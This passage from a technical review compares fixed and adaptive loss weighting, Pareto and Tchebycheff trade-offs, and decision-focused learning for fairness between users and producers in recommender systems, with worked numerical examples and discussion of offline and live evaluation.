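Researchers in other fields have tested adaptive weights more thoroughly. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares adaptive methods with a plain sum of the losses, without tuned weights. The researchers combined the sum with standard precautions against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. No adaptive method consistently beat this approach on image or robot-control tasks. They suggest that adaptive methods often help by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

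In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues tuned the fixed weights. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models to translate from English, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates. For French and Chinese, the results of MGDA, PCGrad and three other adaptive methods all fell on the same trade-off front as those of the fixed weights, and in most runs the adaptive weights barely changed. When one language had little training data (Romanian, with 0.6 million sentence pairs against 41 million for French), fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages at once. The adaptive methods chose nearly equal weights and did worse.

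MGDA also slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. With fixed weights, Xin and colleagues could train a model four times as deep in about the same computing time, and the deeper model improved both translations.

The two studies disagree on some points. Equal weights would have been a poor choice on a street-scene dataset where one loss was about ten times as large as the other. Most of the best models that Xin and colleagues trained on it gave the larger loss less than a fifth of the weight.

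Xin and colleagues also explain how the choice of learning rates can make adaptive methods appear to beat fixed weights. Researchers often try only a few rates, each ten times the last. In the translation tests, shifting such a set of rates changed the results six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings with new random numbers. Wu and colleagues chose Multi-FR's learning rate from five values spaced this way, so repeated runs alone can't show that its lead over fixed weights is real.

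Two studies from 2025 used harder problems. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found that equal weights fall behind adaptive ones when the objectives interfere strongly. When one network predicted 11 properties of molecules, equal weights made it 136% worse on average than separate networks, while Nash-MTL made it 54% worse. But fixed weights copied from the end of a Nash-MTL run did as well as Nash-MTL, because the adaptive weights had settled during training. The copied weights were less reliable, since a set from a run with a different learning rate gave performance losses anywhere from 50% to 95%. MGDA did poorly in a preliminary test with handwritten digits, and Gama and Grassi dropped it from the main tests.

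*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three vision datasets. The table shows the average drop in performance relative to separate models, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Data | Equal weights | Best of 20 fixed weightings | AutoScale | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (NuScenes) | 1.1% | −0.4% | −0.4% | 5.6% |
| Street scenes (CityScapes) | 10.6% | −1.4% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
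| Indoor scenes (NYUv2) | 1.0% | −6.7% | −5.7% | 0.1% |

On the street scenes, MGDA beat the separate model at labelling each part of the image, but its error at telling individual objects apart was 68% higher. This comparison has the same flaw as the one for Multi-FR, but here it favours the fixed weights, which are the best of 20 attempts. That selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 percentage points. The average also weights all tasks equally, which MGDA is not designed to do.

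Those 20 attempts take about eight times as long as one MGDA run. AutoScale saves most of that time by using the first fifth of training to find weights that keep the gradients balanced, for example in length. It then fixes those weights and trains on an ordinary weighted sum for the other four-fifths, while offering much of the convenience of MGDA.

None of these four studies includes a recommender, and recommenders have different losses and data. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) calls the evidence mixed and treats fixed and adaptive weighting as interchangeable components. For a platform with two or three objectives, MGDA has to beat a tuned weighted sum, and Multi-FR's grid-search test was too uneven to show that it does.

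### What a weighted sum can't reach

There is a theoretical reason to expect fixed weights to fail in some cases. Suppose a platform can choose among three policies, with the following accuracy and producer losses:

- Policy 1: (0, 1)
- Policy 2: (1, 0)
- Policy 3: (0.6, 0.6)

All three policies are Pareto optimal. If accuracy has weight *w* and producers have weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums for policies 1, 2 and 3 are 1 − *w*, *w* and 0.6. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always 0.5 or less, so policy 3 never has the lowest sum. Minimising the larger of the two losses does select policy 3, because its larger loss is 0.6, while that of each other policy is 1.

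*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) already cited this limitation as a reason to look beyond weighted sums, but it remained unclear whether the limitation matters for models that people actually train. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu, Xian and colleagues proved that it can matter even for very simple, linear networks. When the shared layer of these networks is too narrow to serve every task well, fixed weights generally miss part of the front, especially the balanced compromises in the middle.

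Hu and colleagues confirmed this with data on a robot arm, using a network that had to predict three forces from a single shared number. Nearly all the solutions from 100,000 random weightings favoured one or two of the forces, while MGDA reached a balanced point in the middle. This doesn't contradict Xin and colleagues, who used much larger networks. In Hu and colleagues' setting, the conflict disappears once the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks. They also say that they aren't recommending MGDA in particular.

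A larger model doesn't remove a recommender's conflict, because two songs can't both be first in the same list. But the platform can randomise between policies. If it uses policy 1 for half of all visits and policy 2 for the other half, the average losses are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than policy 3 on both objectives. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, randomising between two models can give any outcome on the straight line between them, so the front can no longer curve the wrong way.

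The calculation assumes that losses are linear in the policy, meaning that a mixture's loss is the average of its policies' losses. This holds for NDCG and for an item's exposure, because both are averages over the rankings that users see. A squared exposure gap isn't linear, but randomising helps even more there, because the mixture's loss can be lower than the average. If policy 1 gives a group of producers 10 percentage points too much exposure and policy 2 gives them 10 points too little, the squared gap is 0.01 under either policy and 0 under an even mixture.

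Randomising makes the balanced outcome available, but a weighted sum may still not select it, because the front is now a straight line, as in the two-song example. Squaring the losses solves this. If policy 2 has probability *q*, the total becomes *wq*² + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)², which is smallest at *q* = 1 − *w*, so each weight gives a different mixture.

The argument applies to policies, not to a neural network's parameters, so training can still get stuck before it reaches the best mixture. The losses are also averages over many visits, but someone who visits only once gets a list from one policy or the other.

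### Where MGDA stops

MGDA can reach balanced points, but it isn't designed to find them. It stops at the first Pareto stationary point it reaches, as *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) notes, and every point on the front is stationary. *Accelerating Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation via Predictive-Gradient Catalysts* (2026) compares MGDA's weights with fixed ones by plotting the length of the combined gradient for a small test problem. The gradient vanishes along the whole set of Pareto optimal solutions with MGDA's weights, whereas fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 single out one region of the trade-off.

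A model with two parameters shows what this means in practice. Let the losses be

$$L_{\text{accuracy}} = x^2+y^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{fairness}} = (x-1)^2+y^2$$

Both losses want *y* to be 0, but accuracy is best at *x* = 0 and fairness is best at *x* = 1. The Pareto optimal solutions are therefore all the points with *y* = 0 and *x* between 0 and 1. With small steps, training ends at these values of *x*:

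| Starting point (*x*, *y*) | Accuracy loss multiplied by | MGDA | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 1) | 10 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

In the first three rows, the gradients point in the same direction along *y* and in opposite directions along *x*, so MGDA lowers *y* and leaves *x* unchanged. The final compromise therefore depends on the starting value of *x*, whereas equal weights lead to the same compromise from any starting point. If a team starts with a model fully trained for accuracy, at (0, 0), MGDA leaves it unchanged. Noisy batches would disturb this in a real system, but they wouldn't make the compromise any more deliberate.

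In the last row, the change of units raises the accuracy loss under MGDA, measured in its original units, from 0.25 to 0.78. Chen and Liu (2026) point out in *SIMS* that such rescaling leaves the set of Pareto optimal solutions unchanged and affects only which of them training favours. Fixed weights also depend on units, but dividing the accuracy weight by 10 exactly undoes the change, whereas MGDA has no such weight to correct.

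Normalising the gradients makes the choice of units less arbitrary, but it can remove the guarantee that every objective improves. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), a method for language models, divides each gradient by its loss to compute the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. In the earlier example, the gradients were (2, 0) for accuracy and (−1, 1) for fairness. If their losses are 2 and 0.5, the weights are 0.77 and 0.23, and the resulting step improves accuracy at a rate of 2.6 but worsens fairness at a rate of 1.1.

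With MGDA, whoever initialises the model and writes the loss functions also sets the compromise between users and producers, probably without meaning to. In Multi-FR, the stopping rule adds another hidden preference because it depends only on recall.

### Ways to choose openly

Suppose a platform has trained four models. Each has a lower NDCG than the most accurate model, and each gives some producers less exposure than the promised minimum.

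| Model | NDCG lost | Producers below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 8% |
| D | 12% | 0% |

No model dominates another, so the platform needs a rule, and different rules ask it to decide different things.

| Rule | What the platform decides | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | How much of one loss makes up for a point of the other | D |
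| Smallest worst loss | Which units make the losses comparable | C |
| Tchebycheff, NDCG weighted five to one | How large a loss on each side is equally bad | B |
| At most 10% of producers below the minimum | The limit, and what to maximise within it | C |

Multi-FR chooses the run with the **smallest worst loss** from its five runs, and the result depends on the units. If the team counted NDCG losses in tenths of a percentage point, B's losses would be 20 and 20 and C's would be 50 and 8, so the rule would choose B instead of C.

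A common solution is to rescale each loss so that the best model scores 0 and the worst scores 1. C then wins again, with a worst loss of 0.42 against 0.50 for B. But if the team had never trained D, the ranges would be narrower and B would win, even though B and C are unchanged. Setting the scales beforehand is safer. The platform could, for instance, state how large a drop in NDCG would be as serious as 10% of producers missing the minimum.

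**Tchebycheff scalarisation.** This method makes the comparison explicit. The platform sets a preference weight $\lambda_i$ for each objective and a reference value $z_i$, usually the best result it believes possible, and training minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\max_i\ \lambda_i\,(L_i - z_i)$$

The weights have a fairly direct meaning. In the mixture of policies 1 and 2, weights of 0.75 for accuracy and 0.25 for producers lead to losses of 0.25 and 0.75, so accuracy has three times the weight and a third of the loss. A weighted sum with the same weights would choose policy 1 alone.

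Chen and colleagues also describe a smooth version, which trains faster:

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i(L_i-z_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

If the weighted shortfalls are 0.30 and 0.20 and μ is 0.1, the larger one gets 73% of the influence on the next step. If μ is 0.01, the larger one gets almost all of the influence.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes both the Tchebycheff method and MGDA for training language models. Both take the objectives as input, but the Tchebycheff method also needs preference weights. The paper's version of Tchebycheff uses the best result so far as the reference value, so the team doesn't have to guess it. However, as that value changes during training, the same weights can imply a different compromise.

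In the vision tests by Yang and colleagues, a smooth Tchebycheff method had lower average performance than the best fixed weights on all three datasets. The method isn't designed to maximise the average, so a platform that cares mainly about the average has no reason to use it.

**Models that learn the whole Pareto front.** A platform may not know which trade-off it wants until it sees the options. Training a separate model for each option takes a lot of compute, so some methods, such as MoFIR, train one model that takes the preference weights as an extra input. In *Pareto Front Approximation for Multi-Objective Session-Based Recommender Systems*, Wilm, Normann and Stepprath (2024) built one called MultiTRON for the online shop OTTO, to balance clicks against orders. For each training example, they draw random weights, feed them to the model and use them to combine the two losses. Staff can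 then change the weights without retraining the model.

One risk of such a model is that it does each task slightly worse than a model trained for that task alone. When Wilm and colleagues put all the weight on clicks, MultiTRON's recall was 2.2% and 1.1% lower on two datasets than that of a model trained only on clicks, and 2.8% higher on a third, so the loss was small at worst. They also ran a live test with four groups of customers, each with different weights. Settings that predicted orders better offline had higher order rates in the live test, and the same held for clicks. The learned trade-off therefore carried over to real customers, at least for these two commercial objectives, but the test didn't include fairness.

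For any given weights, the model still minimises a weighted sum, which on its own would miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Wilm and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the weighted losses towards being equal, much as Tchebycheff scalarisation does. The platform still has to choose a setting, but it can see the trade-offs of each one first. It also needs to control who can change the setting, since a small adjustment could move exposure between thousands of producers overnight.

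The platform can also set limits on some results as constraints and maximise something else within them. *ACT* (2025) applies this to the weights in a recommender's ranking formula. The system searches a grid of weights, discards those that break any limit according to an offline estimate, and keeps the smallest of the rest. It repeats the search regularly, for example daily, because users and the rest of the ranking system change. People decide only the limits, and adjusting the weights becomes routine maintenance.

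The advantage of limits over all the other rules is that outsiders can understand them. A producer can check a promise of 5% of exposure but can do little with a preference weight of 0.25. Rescaling a loss for training also leaves the promise unchanged. But a limit rules out even a tiny violation and gives no credit for doing better than required. In the example, raising the limit from 7% to 8% of producers would switch the platform from D to C and recover seven points of NDCG. A platform should therefore check the results for nearby limits before committing to one.

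Limits can also conflict. If the platform promises that at most 10% of producers will fall below the minimum and that NDCG will drop by no more than 3%, none of the four models qualifies. The platform then has to train a better model or decide which promise to relax.

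## What is gained by learning relevance and allocation together?

A more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better allocation. Suppose two users have one slot each, and the platform has promised one slot to each of two producers, A and B. The table shows the true relevance, which the platform has to estimate.

| | Producer A | Producer B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| User 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

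Both users prefer A, but user 2 would lose far more by getting B. The best allocation therefore gives B to user 1 and A to user 2, for a total relevance of 1.5. The only other allocation that keeps the promise gives A to user 1 and B to user 2, for a total of 1.2.

Two models estimate the scores, and the platform picks the allocation with the higher predicted total.

| | Scores for user 1 (A, B) | Scores for user 2 (A, B) | Mean squared error | True total of the chosen allocation |
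|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.98, 0.72 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.0064 | 1.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.0400 | 1.5 |

Each of Model 1's scores is off by only 0.08, but the errors give the wrong allocation the higher total, 1.36 to 1.34. Model 2's squared error is six times as large, but its scores still lead to the correct allocation because they are all too low by the same 0.2, which lowers both totals equally.

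Decision regret is the loss from acting on predicted scores instead of the true ones. If *s* stands for the true scores, *ŝ* for the predicted ones and *x*\*(·) for the best allocation that keeps the promise, then

$$\text{regret} = s\cdot x^*(s) - s\cdot x^*(\hat s)$$

This is 0.3 for model 1 and 0 for model 2.

A standard test of ranking quality wouldn't detect model 1's mistake, because the model correctly ranks A above B for both users. Without the promise to B, the platform would rightly show A to both. With the promise, the platform must also account for how *much* more each user wants A. The true differences are 0.1 for user 1 and 0.4 for user 2, but model 1 estimates them as 0.26 and 0.24.

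### Training on regret

Decision-focused learning trains the model to reduce regret. For each training example, it does the following:

1. Predict the relevance scores.
2. Solve the allocation problem for those scores, including the fairness requirement.
3. Compare the result with the best allocation for the true scores, which in practice come from recorded clicks or ratings.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the regret.

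The last step is difficult because allocations change in jumps. If model 1's score for user 1 and producer B rises from 0.72 to 0.73, the platform still chooses the wrong allocation and regret stays at 0.3. Once the score passes 0.74, regret drops to 0. The gradient of regret is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for NDCG.

Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas developed a substitute loss that is never below the regret and has a usable gradient. Up to a constant factor, the gradient with respect to the predicted scores is

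$$x^*(2\hat s - s) - x^*(s)$$

The scores 2*ŝ* − *s* are what the model would predict if all its errors were twice as large. For model 1, they are 1.06 and 0.64 for user 1, and 0.54 and 0.46 for user 2, so the wrong allocation wins by a wide margin. The gradient is then +1 for the two user-producer pairs in the wrong allocation and −1 for the two in the right one. A descent step of size 0.01 lowers the predicted scores of the wrong pairs and raises those of the right pairs, giving 0.97, 0.73, 0.63 and 0.37. The right allocation now wins by 1.36 to 1.34. Training continues for four more steps, until the right allocation would win even with the errors doubled, which gives the model some safety margin.

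The gradient for model 2 is zero from the start, so training never corrects the model's error of 0.2. A platform that also uses the scores elsewhere, for example to show people a "92% match", can't rely on a model trained only on regret.

### A linear programme inside the model

Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, apply this method to ranking. Their system, SPOFR, uses a neural network to score each item separately. It then passes the scores to the exposure linear programme by Singh and Joachims, which returns the probability of each item taking each position. For every group of items *g*, the programme enforces

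$$\big|\,\text{average exposure of } g - \text{average exposure of all items}\,\big| \le \delta$$

The platform chooses the limit δ. SPOFR solves the programme during training and whenever it ranks a list, so every list's policy meets the limit on average over the rankings that the policy might draw.

Methods that add a fairness penalty to the training loss don't offer this guarantee. Their penalty applies to the average over many searches, so a gap of 0.1 in favour of one group can cancel out an equal gap in favour of another. They also use a penalty weight λ instead of a limit, so a team has to train many models to find a λ that keeps unfairness below a given level.

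Kotary and colleagues tested SPOFR on data about 1,000 German loan applicants and on web pages from Microsoft's search engine Bing, arranged in lists of 20, with simulated clicks for training. They compared it with two penalty-based methods: FULTR, which uses policy gradients, and DELTR, which penalises unfairness only in the top position. SPOFR achieved higher DCG with smaller exposure gaps, and its DCG came close to the highest possible as the limit was relaxed. Only SPOFR met the chosen limit on every test list. Increasing λ in FULTR and DELTR didn't consistently make the results fairer.

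These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from joint training. The linear programme would enforce the same limit on scores from an ordinary model, but the main tests don't include that combination. Kotary and colleagues also note that the ranking tasks may be relatively easy for a powerful model. If so, an ordinary model might predict relevance well enough to leave little regret for joint training to reduce.

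SPOFR's guarantee also covers only one list at a time. In the two-user example, the guarantee to producers covers both users, so training through it would require solving for both lists together. If the guarantee covered a whole platform, a single training example could include thousands of users.

Solving the linear programme for even one list takes a lot of computing, with 400 unknowns for a list of 20 items and 10,000 for a list of 100. One pass through 100,000 training lists means solving at least 100,000 of these programmes. Solvers can save time by starting from the previous solution for the same list, since the scores change only slightly between updates. But Kotary and colleagues say the method's main disadvantage is that running time grows with list length.

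### Ordered weighted averages

Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, reduce this cost by moving fairness from the constraints into the objective. Their system, SOFaiR, chooses the policy that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{DCG} + \lambda\,\text{OWA}(\text{group exposures})$$

The ordered weighted average (OWA) is the generalised Gini function that some re-rankers use, with weights that add up to 1. It gives the most weight to the group with the least exposure.

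With no fairness constraints left, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm can solve the problem by repeated sorting, as it does for those re-rankers. Sorting 100 items takes far less time than solving a linear programme with 10,000 unknowns. The algorithm also outputs a mixture of rankings, which the platform can draw from directly, whereas SPOFR first has to break its table of probabilities down into rankings.

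The OWA has a kink wherever two groups swap places in the order of exposure, because their weights swap too. SOFaiR therefore uses a smoothed version that gets closer to the exact function in each round. Dinh and colleagues show that the model can still be trained with the substitute gradient, the difference between two allocations, by rewriting the problem as a linear programme. This programme has one constraint for every possible order of the groups, which would mean 5,040 for seven groups, but they never solve it. Both allocations in this gradient come from the fast sorting method, and SOFaiR computes the one for the true scores only once, before training.

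Dinh and colleagues compared SOFaiR with SPOFR, FULTR and DELTR on web-search data. They report that SOFaiR was faster than SPOFR and substantially fairer than earlier methods. On Yahoo data with 20-item lists, FULTR and DELTR had larger average exposure gaps than SPOFR, and many of their lists had unusually large gaps.

To gain this speed, the platform goes back to choosing a weight λ instead of a limit. The weight applies to each list separately, so gaps can't cancel out between lists, but the platform still has to test how large a gap each λ allows.

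Dinh and colleagues also argue that SPOFR's constraints can become impossible to satisfy with more than two groups. This can happen when exposure must match merit, as in the original linear programme, but not when the constraint is equal exposure, because a completely random order satisfies that for any number of groups.

### An application to films and studios

SPOFR and SOFaiR rank search results, where everyone who types the same query gets the same scores. Guindon's master's thesis at HEC Montréal, *Decision-Focused Learning for Multi-Stakeholder Recommender Systems* (2023), applies the idea to personalised recommendation by combining SPOFR and FULTR with neural collaborative filtering. This method learns a list of numbers for each user and film and uses a neural network to turn them into a score.

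Guindon added production companies to the MovieLens 1M data, which gave 1,262 real producers instead of the genres or single films that many studies use. Treating each studio as its own group made too many of the 20-film training lists count as perfectly fair, so Guindon divided the studios into two groups. The 65 studios with more than 1,800 ratings each together had 65% of all ratings, and the other 1,197 had 35%, although the two groups had similar numbers of films and similar average ratings. Fairness between such large groups doesn't protect any particular small studio, and the same limit applies to the genres in Multi-FR's tests.

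Both methods kept ranking quality high when combined with the personalised model, and SPOFR gave better control than FULTR over the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Guindon also applied the linear programme to scores from ordinary training, but the thesis doesn't list an improvement over that two-stage approach among its main findings. Guindon used FairRec as a separate step after scoring to spread exposure across individual studios.

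### Prediction error, unequal error and regret

A model trained only on regret may predict much better for some groups than for others. Wang and Chen therefore train on three losses:

- **Prediction error** is the mean squared error of the predicted benefits.
- **Prediction disparity** is how far the groups' mean squared errors lie from their average.
- **Decision regret** is the loss of fairness in the final allocation that results from wrong predictions.

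Wang and Chen measure the fairness of an allocation with α-fairness, a family of welfare functions. If *u* is what a person gains from the allocation, the basic version adds up $u^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over all people. With α = 0, only the total gain matters, and larger values of α give more weight to those who gain least. They apply the function first within groups and then between groups.

For regret, the gradient has three factors:

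$$\frac{\partial\,\text{regret}}{\partial\theta} = -\,\frac{\partial W}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial\hat r}\cdot\frac{\partial\hat r}{\partial\theta}$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *r̂* for the predicted benefits, *d* for the allocation and *W* for the allocation's fairness, measured using the true benefits. The middle factor is the decision Jacobian, a table of how much each person's allocation changes when each prediction changes.

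Suppose a clinic has three units of care for two patients. Each unit brings patient 1 a benefit of 4 and patient 2 a benefit of 1. With α = 2, the fairest allocation gives them one and two units, so their total benefits are 4 and 2. The decision Jacobian then implies these changes:

| If this prediction rises by 0.1 | Patient 1's care | Patient 2's care |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1's benefit per unit | −0.008 | +0.008 |
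| Patient 2's benefit per unit | +0.033 | −0.033 |

An error about patient 2 shifts four times as much care as an equal error about patient 1, and training on regret takes this into account. With α = 1, the fairest policy gives both patients the same share of the budget whatever the predictions are. The Jacobian is then zero, so prediction errors cause no regret.

These allocations change smoothly, so Wang and Chen don't need the substitute gradient that SPOFR uses. With a single budget, they derive an exact formula for the Jacobian. With several budgets, no such formula exists, so they use software that differentiates the conditions an optimal allocation must satisfy.

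### Which training rule worked best?

Wang and Chen ran their first test on records of 48,784 patients, grouped by race. They constructed each patient's benefit from the number of chronic conditions and the avoidable costs of treatment. The table shows results with α = 2 for a simple linear model and a neural network with two layers of 64 units. Regret is given as a fraction of the best achievable fairness score, and lower is better in every column.

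| Training losses and rule | Regret, linear model | Regret, network | Disparity, network | Squared error, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.193 | 0.139 | 21.2 | 118.9 |
| Regret only | 0.229 | 0.129 | 71.0 | 270.3 |
| All three, equal fixed weights | 0.131 | 0.130 | 25.3 | 126.8 |
| All three, PCGrad | 0.216 | 0.130 | 24.8 | 136.0 |
| All three, Nash-MTL | 0.172 | 0.129 | 25.8 | 126.4 |
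| All three, MGDA | 0.218 | 0.134 | 28.1 | 134.2 |

Training the network only on regret more than doubled its squared error. This makes sense because, with a single budget, the allocation depends only on the ratios between predicted benefits. Doubling every prediction leaves the allocation unchanged, so regret doesn't penalize errors in the overall level. Adding the other two losses removed most of the extra error and disparity without noticeably increasing regret.

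With the linear model, training only on regret led to more regret than ordinary training. Regret is difficult to minimise directly, and the prediction error seems to guide the model towards a better solution. Fixed weights did best here by a wide margin, while MGDA and PCGrad did worse than ordinary training.

The second test simulated allocating three resources to 200 people in two groups. MGDA had higher regret than ordinary training with all three model sizes, for example 0.431 against 0.248 with a small network. With the largest network, its disparity was 0.098, compared with 0.228 for ordinary training. Nash-MTL had the lowest regret with that network (0.209), but its disparity was as high as ordinary training's. PCGrad gave the best balance of regret and disparity with the small network.

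Fixed weights failed when α was 4 in the patient test. All three settings that Wang and Chen tried gave the same results as training on regret alone, with a squared error of 378, while Nash-MTL and PCGrad kept it near 140. This is probably because regret becomes so large at α = 4 that a weight of 1 or less on the other losses has almost no effect. A team using fixed weights would have to rescale the losses first. MGDA failed in this setting too, so these tests give no reason to prefer it to simpler rules.

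The disparity loss had the largest effect when the groups were very different. In the simulation, Wang and Chen raised the imbalance between groups in steps from 0 to 0.8. Adding the disparity loss to ordinary training lowered disparity from 0.311 to 0.174 at an imbalance of 0.8, but only from 0.078 to 0.072 at 0.2.

None of these tests involved a recommender. Each person received an amount of care or another resource, with no ranked lists or position bias, and the researchers constructed the benefits themselves. The tests show that a model can learn from all three losses at once, but the training rules may rank differently on a platform with millions of users and items.

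### When separate training is enough

Joint training helps most when the model can't represent the true relationship between its inputs and relevance, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Ordinary training minimizes the line's average error, while training on regret can leave larger errors where they don't affect the allocation.

Joint training loses this advantage if the model can represent the true relationship and has enough data. Wang and Chen cite a 2023 result by Elmachtoub and colleagues that two-stage training then has less regret. An intuitive reason is that two-stage training learns from every prediction error, while joint training, which trains on regret, ignores errors that don't change an allocation. Wang and Chen say nobody has yet proved a similar result for their fairness setting.

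Wang and Chen's patient data fits the pattern. The best joint method reduced regret relative to ordinary training by 33% with the linear model, 17% with a small network and 7% with the larger one. Part of this reduction may come from how they selected the models, since they chose the learning rate and stopping point by prediction error for ordinary training but by regret for the joint methods. In the simulation with the larger network, the reduction was only 3%, well within the variation between runs. At α = 0.5 and 1.5, where allocations respond less to errors, the advantage disappeared and some joint methods did worse than ordinary training.

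A platform can estimate how much joint training might gain before trying it. It can train a model in the ordinary way, solve the allocation for held-out users once with the predicted scores and once with their recorded behaviour, and compare the results. If the regret, meaning the relevance lost by using predicted scores, is 2% of total relevance, joint training can't gain more than 2% on that test. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour.

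### What a score for each item can't do

SPOFR and SOFaiR keep a separate allocation step. A platform could instead train a single score that reflects both relevance and fairness and sort by it, as many systems with fairness losses do. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that sorting by a single score can't reach every trade-off between utility and fairness, even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of relevance.

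Their proof uses items that are all equally relevant but belong to two groups, *a* and *b*. Unfairness is the difference between the groups' average position weights in a list. Suppose a list has one item from group *a* and two from group *b*, and the positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50:

| Order | Weight for *a* | Average weight for *b* | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *b* | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
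| *b*, *b*, *a* | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| *b*, *a*, *b* | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Every order has the same utility, so the orders differ only in fairness. A score that depends on an item's own relevance and group must put either all the *a* items first or all the *b* items first. Putting *a* first gives this list the worst possible order, and putting *b* first does the same to a list with two *a* items and one *b* item. Neither choice can produce the fairest order, which has the single item in the middle. The right place for an item depends on the other items in the list, which the score doesn't take into account.

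Adding random noise to the scores doesn't solve the problem. If the noise is independent for each item, the order *a*, *b*, *b* will sometimes come up. A ranker that uses the same random scores but changes every *a*, *b*, *b* to *b*, *b*, *a* will be fairer on average, so the random scores can't be optimal.

This second result depends on measuring unfairness in each list a user sees. Singh and Joachims instead compare groups by their exposure averaged over all the rankings a policy might draw. By that measure, giving all three items the same score and adding noise is perfectly fair, because each item is equally likely to take each position. The counterexample therefore matters most when a single list has large consequences, as when a recruiter searches only once.

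Singh and colleagues also give an example that averages unfairness over many lists, although only for scores without noise. Each list has eight items with relevance from 1 to 5. Removing all unfairness reduces utility from 13.36 to 11.75 (12%) with the best possible score, but only to 13.21 (about 1%) when the order of each list is chosen as a whole.

Trying every order is impractical for longer lists, so Singh and colleagues use beam search, which builds several partial lists side by side:

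1. Sort the items in each group by relevance.
2. Extend each partial list in two ways, once with the next item from each group.
3. Keep the partial lists with the best trade-off between utility and fairness, for example the best four, and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the lists are complete, and choose the best one.

With two groups and four partial lists, beam search compares at most eight options per position. On the simulated lists of eight, beam search came close to the best possible trade-offs, while a trained Plackett-Luce model did no better than the best fixed score. Beam search also gave better trade-offs than Plackett-Luce on criminal-justice records and German credit data, most clearly when fairness had a high weight.

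On MovieLens 100K, beam search did about as well as Plackett-Luce when the relevance model was a linear model that explained 9% of the variation in ratings, and better when it was a model that explained 11%. Both relevance models used only information about the films, such as genre and year, so they couldn't learn individual tastes.

The theorem's limit applies to methods that sort by a learned score, including FULTR. SPOFR and SOFaiR also score items one at a time, but they avoid the limit because their allocation step considers the whole list. The limit matters less for a recommender like Multi-FR if each user always ranks the same catalogue, since a separate score for every user-item pair can then produce any fixed order. It does apply when the candidates change between visits, for example because an earlier stage picks a new shortlist each time.

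This is a strong argument for having an allocation step, but a weaker one for training the relevance model through it. Singh and colleagues trained their relevance models separately, without any fairness loss, and beam search still found better trade-offs than scores trained on utility and fairness together. To justify the extra computation, joint training has to perform better than an ordinary relevance model with the same allocation step, and SPOFR's main tests don't include that comparison.

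## Do the gains hold for real users and producers?

Most of the results come from logged data, which record what people did when an older recommender chose what they saw. A fairer policy would show them different things, so researchers have to guess how they would have reacted. Live tests remove some of this guesswork, and companies have published several for methods meant to help producers or poorly served groups. But none of the tests below uses a model trained on accuracy, user fairness and producer exposure together.

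### What the logs leave out

Suppose a fairness method replaces a hit with an unknown song in 1,000 listeners' lists. In the log, 200 of these listeners played the hit and none played the unknown song, because nobody saw it. An offline test would normally count 200 lost plays, but if 150 listeners would have played the unknown song, the real loss is only 50. Tests that treat the model's own scores as the truth can instead understate the loss, because the model may overrate the unknown song.

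Items are also an imperfect stand-in for producers, and equal exposure doesn't guarantee producers equal income, as *Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes. The order in which people discover producers can also matter. In the model in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, users follow a creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow, so the second-best creator gains no followers among users who saw the best one first. The paper proposes first showing every pair of creators in both orders to equal numbers of users. In simulations with this step, each creator ended up with a fair rank by followers at least 80% of the time. Without it, the worst-off creator did so only 57% or 58% of the time. The benefit shrinks on platforms where some creators already have a large head start.

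Offline tests also keep the same users throughout. Suppose active users have an average NDCG of 0.50, while half the inactive users have 0.40 and the other half 0.20. The gap between the active and inactive averages is 0.20. If the worst-served users leave, the gap falls to 0.10, although nobody's recommendations have improved.

Finally, logged data can't show how users or the recommender would react to a new policy. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a campaign changed a tiny part of people's feeds. Total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15% in the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The paper suggests that the recommender amplified the effect by adapting to the campaign.

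### Industry studies without a live test

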